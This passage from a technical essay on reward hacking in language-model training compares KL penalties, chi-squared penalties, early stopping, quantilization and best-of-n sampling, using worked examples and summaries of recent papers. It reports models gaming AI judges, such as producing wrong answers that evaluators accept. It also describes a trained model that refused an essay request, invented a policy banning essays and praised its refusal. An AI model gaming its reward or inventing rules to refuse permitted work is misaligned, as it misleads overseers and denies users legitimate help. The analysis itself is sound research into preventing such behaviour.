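In the idealized setting, training time corresponds to the piece rate, so stopping early is mathematically a weak incentive. But a stopping time is harder to choose in advance than a flat salary. The homeowner in the kitchen example can rule out a bonus for speed without measuring care, because any bonus would ruin the job. The equivalent in training would be not to train at all, which is a mistake whenever proxy reward and true value covary positively under the starting policy. The developer needs to know when more training stops increasing true value, and that requires either evidence about true value or an assumption like Karwowski and colleagues' angle.

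A developer could also use that evidence to improve the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that learned to make an automatic evaluator approve wrong solutions. Stopping when validation accuracy was highest could avoid the collapse but, according to the paper, "does not fix the underlying vulnerability". Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse as training continued, which made early stopping unnecessary.

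Some measures may still be worth keeping out of the reward. Using a measure to choose among a few dozen saved versions of a model optimizes it only slightly, whereas training on it gives the model many chances to exploit the measure's flaws. Some evidence is also hard to turn into a reward. OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off, which might have been enough to reject that version but would have been a poor training signal.

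Early stopping also relies on the starting policy for unmeasured qualities, much as a flat salary relies on what teachers do willingly. Suppose a model flatters users in a third of its answers before reward training. If flattering and honest answers have the same distribution of proxy rewards, the share stays at a third in the idealized setting, no matter when the developer stops. If the proxy favours flattery, stopping earlier limits the increase but cannot bring the share below a third.

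## What KL penalties prevent and what they miss

With a KL penalty, as with early stopping, qualities that the reward doesn't score depend on the starting policy. Ziegler and colleagues, who were among the first to use the penalty in RLHF, relied on this deliberately in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained models to continue passages of text in a given style, asked people to judge the style, and counted on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

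This is very close to the multitask argument, with style as the measured task and coherence as the unmeasured one. The reference policy writes coherently without any reward for it. The other remedy is to reward the neglected task, as Long Ouyang and colleagues did in 2022 when they also trained their model on ordinary text so that it would not get worse at standard language tests.

### Keeping the scores accurate

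Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep responses varied and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid. Variety can count as another unmeasured task, but the concern about valid scores is unrelated to neglect. That concern is now the usual reason for the penalty, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it too. Even so, Korbak's *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) remarks that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood".

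Some developers also want stable training. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how good an action is from responses that a slightly older version of the policy wrote, and these estimates are reliable only while the current policy stays close to that version. A single large update can therefore destabilize training even if the reward is perfect.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models become less accurate on unfamiliar responses in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They called a response supported if each of its tokens (the words and word fragments that make up a model's text) could plausibly have come next in the reward model's training data. They then paired responses that the language model generated during its training with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with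 a stronger "gold" model about which answer was better in 75.9% of pairs with supported responses, but in only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Unsupported responses also became more common as training progressed.

This supports the engineers' rationale but also shows a weakness in the penalty. KL divergence measures distance from the starting policy, while the reward model's accuracy depends on distance from its training data. If that data came from other models, a policy can stay close to its starting point and still write answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. It may also be penalized for answers that the reward model scores accurately. Dai and colleagues therefore assign the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leave other tokens' values unchanged. This penalty is selective, like He and colleagues' method.

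### Large errors at a small distance

Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy close to the reference can still exploit the reward a great deal if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, which contradicts another assumption of the usual rationale. They write the proxy reward as true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so that extreme errors, like extreme financial returns, are rare but not very rare.

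When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any target reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To add at least c to the average reward, the policy can give responses with errors above a high threshold t with probability c/t, since c/t times t is c. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much more common the policy has made these responses. Because the error is heavy-tailed, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

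For example, suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. The average error under the reference policy is then 1.5. With c = 10, the construction gives these policies:

| Threshold t | Share of extreme responses | Average error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

A policy can behave almost exactly like the reference policy but get an enormous reward once in 100,000 responses. If true value is light-tailed, such a small KL divergence from the reference can raise it by only a vanishing amount, so the developer sees a large gain in reward with almost no improvement in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

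Weakening the incentive by raising β does not help when the reward is heavy-tailed. In the formula for the best policy, Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, and this average is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum. As in the kitchen example, even the smallest incentive is too strong, but here the true value stays at its starting level instead of collapsing.

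These policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing under a fixed β, which might still allow true value to grow. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A policy can use that fixed divergence for better answers, more frequent hacking or both. Once hacked responses score highly enough, the policy loses less reward by giving up some quality than by hacking less often. Better answers and hacking then compete for the limited divergence, as a teacher's tasks compete for time in the working day.

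### When the penalty is unnecessary

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, Kwa and colleagues' other main result applies. True value then grows without limit as β approaches zero, so the developer should make β as small as possible. Since no β is large enough when the errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty has little use in either case.

One exception falls between the two cases. Suppose true value and error are independent and exponentially distributed, with averages of 1 and 2. As the penalty weight β falls toward 2, average true value rises from 1 toward 2, while average error grows without limit. Below 2, there is no best policy. A penalty with β slightly above 2 is therefore both necessary and useful. Exponential tails count as light under Kwa and colleagues' definition, so their theorem needs a stricter condition than they state. The theorem does hold for normal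 distributions, whose tails are much thinner.

The independence assumption matters more in practice. It is not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right for very good and very bad responses, but for those between −1 and 1 it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Responses with proxy rewards above 6 are then about a million times more likely to be mediocre ones with lucky errors than truly excellent ones. As optimization increases, average true value approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range, and goes no further. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among mediocre responses the better ones need less luck to reach a very high score.)

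Dependence between errors and true value can also make true value fall. Gao and colleagues saw such a fall with reward models that may well have had light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the most likely explanation. A policy that favors responses with large errors may also produce text with features that people dislike. In the three-response example, the only response with an error is also the worst one, and the penalty is useful because true value peaks at an intermediate β. So the penalty is most clearly useful when errors coincide with bad responses, a case the light-tail theorem doesn't cover.

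Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They could not observe the errors directly, so they examined the rewards. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal. The larger model, Starling, gave roughly normal scores to a chatbot's answers, but its scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

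Random samples are unlikely to include rare extremes, so they also searched for sequences that the larger model would score as highly as possible. The best had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's answers. The chatbot was so unlikely to write this sequence that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and add only about 0.02 to the average reward. If rewards were exactly normal, the same KL divergence could allow a gain of more than five standard deviations. The search therefore did not find extreme errors, like those in the table, that could be exploited with little KL divergence. However, it covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and future reward models may differ.

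### Penalizing where a policy ends up

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, proposes two changes to the penalty. One is to replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare responses more frequent. If a policy gives a response 1,000 times more often than the reference does, each unit of probability on that response contributes log 1,000, or 6.9, to the KL divergence and 999 to the chi-squared divergence. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table above, the KL divergence falls towards zero, but the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to 100 million. A chi-squared penalty thus rules out such policies as long as the reward has a finite variance, as it does in that example.

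The penalty also changes the best policy. Under a KL penalty, the probability of a response grows exponentially with its reward, while under a chi-squared penalty it grows linearly and drops to zero when the reward is low enough. In the three-response example, a chi-squared penalty can remove the plain response and leave 95% good responses and 5% hacked ones, for a true value of 0.85. A KL penalty achieves at most 0.54 because it cannot make plain responses rare without making hacked ones much more common.

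The proposal depends on a definition of reward hacking with two conditions. First, the reward must be a proxy, meaning that it correlates positively with true reward under the reference policy's ordinary behaviour. Second, a policy optimized for the proxy must earn less true reward than the reference policy. The first condition excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second sets a clear threshold that separates hacking from overoptimization. At an incentive strength of 2, the three-response policy's true value is past its peak, but at 0.44 it is still higher than the reference policy's 0.37. The policy counts as hacking once the incentive strength passes about 2.24. Because the definition uses total true reward, a policy that neglects one quality does not count as hacking if gains elsewhere make up for the loss.

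From this definition, Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and σ_r and σ_v their standard deviations. If a policy changes the average proxy reward by Δr and the average true reward by Δv, then

Δv/σ_v ≥ (1/ρ)·(Δr/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))

Every term on the right-hand side except the correlation can be measured without further evidence about true reward. Maximizing the right-hand side is equivalent to maximizing the proxy reward minus σ_r·√(1 − ρ²) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The penalty should therefore be weaker when the proxy is better, as a contract theorist would expect from a better measure. In the three-response example, this rule guarantees a true value of at least 0.66 and yields about 0.82.

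But the developer has to estimate ρ, and rare responses can determine its value. If the developer checks 50 ordinary responses, there is about a 60% chance that none of them is the hacked one. In that case, the proxy and true value agree perfectly in the sample, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the rule sets the penalty to zero. Without a penalty, the policy ends up giving only hacked responses.

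The other change is to compare the states that two policies reach, as well as the actions they take there. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but over time it moved patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. This shift raises a penalty on the states visited but barely raises one on actions. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, but they differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools.

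The paper compares penalties in five settings. Higher numbers are better, and each column shows the median true reward over five runs:

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
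| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented a collapse in every setting, but it brought little or no improvement over the reference policy in the pandemic and insulin simulations. For insulin, the gain came from applying the penalty to states as well as actions. A chi-squared penalty on actions alone did no better than the reference, while a KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9. For the tomatoes, using chi-squared instead of KL mattered more than including states. In chatbot training, the difference between the chi-squared and KL penalties was smaller than the variation between KL runs. All these results use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer could choose only by measuring true reward.

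### A reference policy that only imitates

Both kinds of penalty treat the reference policy as safe. But a language model's reference policy usually imitates what people write, and a policy can stay close to that imitation while behaving differently from the people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses this problem for an idealized imitator that uses Bayesian inference to predict what a trusted person would do.

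Suppose an imitator averages over many hypotheses about a person, and gives a weight of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that the person would carry out some harmful plan, when in fact the person never would. A policy that carries out the plan has an infinite KL divergence from the person, but its divergence from the imitator is at most log 1,000, or about 6.9, because the imitator gives the plan at least a thousandth of the probability that the hypothesis does. This limit covers the whole plan, however long it is, while the reward from the plan may keep accumulating, so with enough reward at stake, the penalty won't prevent the plan.

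A KL penalty towards the imitator therefore excludes only what the imitator is sure the person would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* recommends a pessimistic imitator from earlier work by Cohen and colleagues. This imitator also excludes what the person *might* never do, and it asks for help when it is unsure. If it is set to be cautious enough, a penalty towards it is provably at least as strong as one towards the person. However, the imitator may need human oversight indefinitely, and nobody can compute its ideal version.

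This weakens the comparison between a reference policy and unpaid effort. A school that pays a flat salary gets what the teacher would actually do, whereas a developer who uses a strong penalty gets something close to an imperfect model's predictions of what the teacher might do. In the three-response example, the hacked response may have a 1% probability only because the reference policy is uncertain, even if nobody who wrote the training examples would have given it.

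### Two experiments from 2026

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a KL penalty could stop a chatbot from exploiting an AI judge. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold standard and trained a smaller judge, based on Qwen3-14B, on its scores. The smaller judge rated answers from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B against this judge with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every setting led to reward hacking. Liu and colleagues note that this agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty brought no measurable gain in gold score.

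*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, gives a more favourable picture. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions, using a reward model based on preferences from GPT-4.1-Nano. The same AI model then compared their answers with a fixed set of reference answers:

| Model size (parameters) | Before reward training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
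|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

Reward training with a KL penalty doubled the largest model's win rate, from 26.3% to 52.8%. Most of that rise came from the reward training, which brought the win rate to 44.2% without a penalty. The penalty added the other 8.6 percentage points.

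The KL penalty made a larger difference when another AI model judged answers to school math problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 37.5% accuracy. Without a penalty, it learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. The penalty helped less when a fixed rule checked the answers.

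Liu and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues both tried penalty weights of 0.05 and 0.1, so penalty strength does not obviously explain why their results differ. But the same weight can restrain the policy by different amounts. Liu and colleagues' algorithm divides differences in reward by their standard deviation within each group of answers to a prompt, while Ackermann and colleagues used a version that leaves out this division. If most answers come to score nearly 9, the standard deviation shrinks and the division magnifies small differences in score. At a standard deviation of 0.1, a weight of 0.1 restrains the policy only as much as a weight of 0.01 would without the division. A heavier penalty might have prevented hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but it might also have prevented much of the useful learning.

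The experiments also differed in length. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps and checked whether hacking eventually appeared. In the instruction-following experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model for 500 steps and chose which version to keep by its win rate during training. Both results would fit a penalized model that improves for several hundred steps and then deteriorates.

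The scoring models also differed in their training data. Ackermann and colleagues trained their reward model on answers from the same model that served as the reference policy, so a policy that stayed close to the reference gave answers similar to the training data. Liu and colleagues deliberately trained their judge on other models' answers. By the engineers' rationale, the penalty should work better in the first case, and it did. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics judge wasn't trained on the policy's answers either, and the penalty still helped a great deal. That judge was given the correct solution to each problem, so it may have had fewer errors to exploit near the reference policy.

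Win rates from an AI judge may also overstate true value. In other runs, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge that reasoned before scoring. When asked for an essay on personal habits, the trained model refused, invented a policy that banned essays, and praised its own refusal. The gold-standard judge gave this response the top score of 9. Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano both to supply the preferences and to judge the results, so their win rates would not reveal a weakness that the judge and the reward model shared.

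Gradient regularization works without a reference policy. It penalizes the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the average reward changes as training adjusts the model. This steers training away from sharp peaks, where small changes to an answer change its score a lot. If similar answers have similar true value, some scores in a sharp peak must be wrong. In one experiment, strong gradient regularization produced a policy whose answers the reward model scored more accurately than the starting policy's. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this improvement with a KL penalty.

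If a reward model slightly overrates flattery in every kind of answer, there may be no sharp peak for the method to avoid, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could even favour such broad errors. Still, a method aimed at keeping scores accurate did better than the KL penalty without holding the model near its old behaviour, which suggests that much of the penalty's benefit in these experiments came from that accuracy. The result is weaker evidence about Ziegler and colleagues' original use of the penalty, because the experiments measured overall preference and correct answers, and a model could improve on both while losing habits that neither measure covers.

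## Quantilization

Under a KL penalty, a rare response can become common if it scores highly enough. In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the quantilizer, which puts a fixed limit on how much more common any response can become than it is in a base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* suggests a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it.

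### The rule and its guarantee

With a language model as the base distribution π₀, a developer could approximate a quantilizer in four steps:

1. Draw a large number of responses to the prompt from π₀.
2. Rank them by proxy reward.
3. Keep the top fraction q.
4. Return one of these at random.

In the exact version, every response above the cutoff has probability π₀(y)/q, every response below it has probability zero, and a response at the cutoff gets the remaining probability. With q = 1, the quantilizer matches the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer limited to responses with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

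The guarantee follows from the definition. If Q(y) is the quantilizer's probability of giving response y, then

Q(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q

Let c(y) be a hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy reward misses, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all responses gives

Σ Q(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q)·Σ π₀(y)·c(y)

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes, on average, at most ten times as much hidden harm as the base distribution. This holds for every non-negative cost function, including ones the developer has never thought of.

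The quantilizer also gets the most proxy reward of any rule that never multiplies the average hidden cost by more than 1/q, however that cost is spread across responses. A developer who knows nothing about the cost must allow for all of it falling on a single response, so no response can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. The quantilizer gets the most proxy reward within that limit by raising the highest-scoring responses to it, one after another, until the probabilities add up to one.

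In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates this as a guarantee about true value. If the hidden cost averages at most k under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. For a suitable q, no other strategy has a better worst case. Taylor's forum post *Another view of quantilizers* interprets the proxy as an estimate that is accurate on average for ordinary actions but could be very wrong about any particular one. The engineers' rationale for the KL penalty similarly relies on scores being accurate near familiar behaviour.

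### The three-response example

In the three-response example, the hacked response has a proxy reward of 2 and a true value of −2, so its hidden cost is 4. The base distribution gives it one time in a hundred, which makes the average hidden cost 0.04. The last column shows best-of-n sampling with n = 1/q, for comparison:

| q | Share of hacked responses | Average proxy reward | Expected true value | True value, best of 1/q |
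|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 2.5% | 1.03 | 0.925 | – |
| 0.2 | 5% | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 2.00 | −2.00 | −0.90 |

At q = 0.4 the quantilizer drops every plain response and makes the other two 2.5 times as common. Its true value is 0.925, compared with 0.54 for the best KL penalty and 0.85 for a chi-squared penalty. A policy trained with a KL penalty to the same KL divergence, about 0.92, would give the hacked response 22% of the time and have a true value of 0.25. The KL penalty boosts the hacked response more than the good one because the hacked response scores higher, while the quantilizer boosts all responses above the cutoff by the same factor, much as a clipped reward does.

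The limit also rules out the heavy-tailed policies that a KL penalty allows. In the earlier example, the reference policy made errors above 1,000 in one of every billion responses, so a 0.1-quantilizer could make them in at most one of every 100 million.

Quantilization doesn't help if q is too small. In this example, the quantilizer does worse than the base distribution when q is below about 0.05, and it always gives the hacked response when q is 0.01.

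### Tests in simulated environments

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward is wrong in some situations, or states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Their version of a quantilizer explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold δ, and stays there. The choice makes no reference to human behaviour.

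They derive a guarantee for environments where good states are plentiful, so that a threshold of δ leaves at least a share 1 − δ of the states to choose from. Suppose a share ε of all states is corrupt. In the worst case, every corrupt state passes the threshold and has a true reward of zero. The average true reward is then at least

δ·(1 − ε/(1 − δ))

which is highest at δ = 1 − √ε, where it equals (1 − √ε)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent gets at least 94% of the maximum possible reward.

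Everitt and colleagues then tested agents on a small grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. They compared the quantilizer with two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. One version usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and the softmax version takes actions with higher estimates more often. The table shows average true reward over 100 runs. The last column shows the true reward of a quantilizer that follows the definition exactly. It chooses only among the goal and corrupt tiles, because no other tiles pass any of the three thresholds.

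| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Exact quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Quantilizing helped greatly, although results varied widely between runs. With one goal tile, the agents using two of the three thresholds did much worse than the definition implies, probably because of how they explored or estimated rewards. The softmax agent did poorly even though it also acted randomly. Everitt and colleagues explain that random actions give little protection when many actions lead to the same corrupt state. The quantilizer avoids this problem by randomizing over destinations rather than actions.

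Carey's experiments used human demonstrations as the base distribution in three games with misleading proxy rewards. In the first, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finish line, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring fraction q of demonstrations, with q between 0.01 and 0.5.

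In all three games, agents trained purely on the proxy exploited it and did badly, and the quantilizers did better. However, a quantilizer clearly outperformed simple imitation of all the demonstrations only in the hopping robot game, with q = 0.01. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Carey's theory provided a guarantee only for pinball, because the hidden reward there was never positive. However, the pinball quantilizers' in-game scores showed no clear trend as q fell. Imitating better players apparently did not produce better play, so we can learn more from this experiment about the difficulty of imitation than about the guarantee.

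### Best-of-n sampling with language models

The entry *Quantilization* on the forum LessWrong describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The closest common practice is best-of-n sampling. The forum essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats it as a naive way to build a quantilizer, with a language model as the base distribution.

Best-of-n has the same kind of limit, because a response can win only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Average hidden cost therefore rises at most n-fold, as it does for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Under the same limit, the quantilizer gets more proxy reward. If no two responses tie, the best-of-10 winner scores higher than 91% of ordinary responses on average, compared with 95% for a response from a 0.1-quantilizer. Best-of-n scores lower because it raises probability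 by the full factor of n only for the very highest-scoring responses.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest possible average reward at each KL divergence, and finds in experiments that best-of-n comes close to it throughout. But policies with similar proxy rewards and the same KL divergence can differ greatly in true value. In the three-response example, best-of-6 has an average proxy reward of 1.01 and a true value of 0.78. At the same KL divergence, the policy with the highest possible average proxy reward scores 1.06 but has a true value of only 0.37.

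The limit on hidden cost grows with n, so best-of-n can still overoptimize, as Gao and colleagues found. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. One of their remedies is soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and chooses one of them at random. This is closer to a quantilizer, although responses with higher scores are still more likely to be chosen.

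*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft selection on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. As the number of candidate movements grew, ordinary best-of-n increasingly chose movements whose predicted scores were too high. The robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely without selection, and about 8 to 9 percentage points more with soft selection from 75 candidates and a suitable degree of randomness. Very soft selection lost most of this gain, much as a quantilizer with q near 1 hardly differs from its base distribution.

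Other methods correct the scores instead of randomizing the choice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) develops a pessimistic version of best-of-n that works with a single reward model, without retraining it. The paper also describes an earlier method that is provably optimal if the reward model's average squared error is small on the base model's responses, which is close to Taylor's assumption about the proxy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) concludes that best-of-n is not optimal in general and that using the extra samples more deliberately can do better.

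### Where a trusted base distribution comes from

A tenfold increase in harm is acceptable only if the base distribution does very little harm. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting a language model to describe what a good person would do. The model might instead imitate someone who merely believes they are good, or a deceptive AI posing as a good person. Choosing among more samples makes these rare cases more likely to be selected. The essay concludes that a quantilizer offers little advantage over the underlying model, since whatever makes it more capable also makes it more dangerous.

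One commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers, not safer than the model they sample from. That seems right, but it leaves the base distribution as the main source of risk. The limit offers some protection against an imperfect imitator. If the imitator gives a harmful plan a probability of one in a thousand, a 0.1-quantilizer will carry it out at most 1% of the time, though that is still far too high for a catastrophic plan. A KL penalty, by contrast, might not prevent the plan at all if the reward were large enough.

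### Choosing q

Under this guarantee, a developer can choose the q that maximizes average proxy reward minus k/q, which requires an estimate of k, the average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour. In the three-response example, any estimate between 0.01 and 0.41 gives q = 0.4, so the estimate needn't be precise. But, as with the chi-squared penalty, a developer who checks only a small sample may see no hacked responses and so estimate k as zero. The formula would then give the smallest possible q.

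The computation required also limits how small q can be, since producing one response from the top thousandth takes about a thousand samples. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that this is competitive with using a larger model. A commenter suggests training a second model on the selected responses, which would move the extra computation from use to training.

### Repeated decisions

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make many decisions. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten decisions in a row, each action is at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution, but a particular sequence of ten can be 10 billion times as likely.

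This does no extra damage if each decision causes separate harm, because the total harm then still rises at most tenfold. The danger is harm from a combination of actions. For example, an automated bookkeeper might make a series of transfers that are each ordinary but together empty an account.

The developer can restore the guarantee by applying the rule once to the entire plan. For a chatbot, this means ranking complete answers, as best-of-n does, rather than quantilizing each word. This approach becomes harder as tasks get longer, because the developer has to sample and score complete plans and because a fixed q allows less improvement per decision.

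### Unlimited harms and hidden benefits

Carey's theorem allows a single action to be arbitrarily harmful, as long as the average harm under the base distribution is small. It does require an upper limit on hidden benefit, meaning value that the proxy misses. A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reverses this condition, warning that the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm of an action has no upper limit.

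To see why, suppose plain responses contain a useful warning that the reward model ignores, so their true value is 2 instead of 0. The base distribution then has an expected true value of 1.57, but the 0.4-quantilizer still drops every plain response, so its expected true value is only 0.925. If hidden benefits are at most b, Carey's guarantee still holds but is weaker by b·(1 − q)/q, which is nine times b at q = 0.1. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits are not, either imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

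The commenter's worry is still reasonable in practice, because the average harm is hard to estimate when most of it comes from extremely rare actions.

### A maximizer with a few bits

Another objection is that a quantilizer is little more than a maximizer with restricted output. If a maximizer can only pick a number from a list of 1,000 actions drawn at random from the base distribution, its output is about ten bits, and its choice will typically be in about the top thousandth of that distribution. On this view, anyone who doubts that restricting a maximizer's output makes it safe should have the same doubts about quantilizers.

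The comparison is fair when the maximizer has to choose from such a list, which is best-of-1,000. But a maximizer that can use its ten bits freely might specify a short program that no person would write. If that program has a probability of one in a billion under human behaviour, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 runs it at most once in a million times. The protection comes from the base distribution, not from the small number of bits. Even a few bits can be too many. In the three-response example, fewer than seven are enough to select the hacked response every time.

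### Robust contracts

The quantilizer's guarantee doesn't depend on assumptions about effort or competing tasks. In the kitchen example, offering a bonus for speed changes how the builder works, whereas a homeowner who quantilizes picks a job at random from the fastest tenth of those that builders do on a fixed wage. If 1% of fixed-wage jobs are dangerously careless, the chance of picking a careless one is at most 10%, whatever the reason for the carelessness.

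The theory of robust contracts, which is about finding the pay scheme with the best worst case, is a closer economic analogue. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers a principal who knows only some of the actions available to an agent. Neither party minds risk, and pay can't be negative. Suppose the agent receives a third of output, and a known action would earn the agent 400 after costs. The agent will only choose a different action if it earns at least as much, so the agent's pay must be at least 400. The principal gets twice what the agent is paid, and is therefore sure of at least 800. Carroll proves that no other contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one, which pays the agent a fixed share of output. This is because the principal knows only a minimum for the agent's earnings, and a fixed share turns it into a minimum for the principal.

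The two arguments have a similar structure. Carroll multiplies the agent's known minimum earnings by a fixed ratio to get a minimum for the principal's earnings, and Taylor multiplies the known average harm by 1/q to get a maximum for the quantilizer's average harm. Neither argument requires probabilities for what the designer doesn't know.

But Carroll's principal can measure output correctly and doesn't know exactly which actions the agent can take, whereas Taylor's designer can list the actions but doesn't know what they are really worth. As a result, a linear contract leaves the agent free to take unfamiliar actions, since the principal shares in whatever they produce, whereas a quantilizer never takes an action that is absent from the base distribution.

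Carroll's result also supports linear pay, not weak pay. With a single known action that produces output Y at cost C, the best share is √(C/Y). An action that produces 1,800 at a cost of 200 gives the one-third share in the example, while a cost of 800 would double the share to two-thirds. The incentive gets stronger as the known work becomes more costly, and it doesn't depend on unmeasured tasks.

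Randomization can help in both theories. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that whenever the best linear contract in Carroll's model pays the agent a positive share, the principal can improve the guarantee by choosing at random between linear contracts. As with the quantilizer, this helps only if the worst case can't depend on the outcome of the draw, which is a reasonable assumption for a reward model whose errors are fixed before sampling begins.

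## Reward clipping and caps on pay

A developer can get much the same effect as a quantilizer by clipping the reward. But engineers use the word "clipping" for three procedures, one of which leaves rewards alone:

| What the developer clips | Formula | Does the reward change? |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward in a video game | clip(r, −1, 1) | Yes |
| A reward model's score | clip(r, −c, c) | Yes |
| The change in a response's probability | clip(π_new(y)/π_old(y), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) | No |

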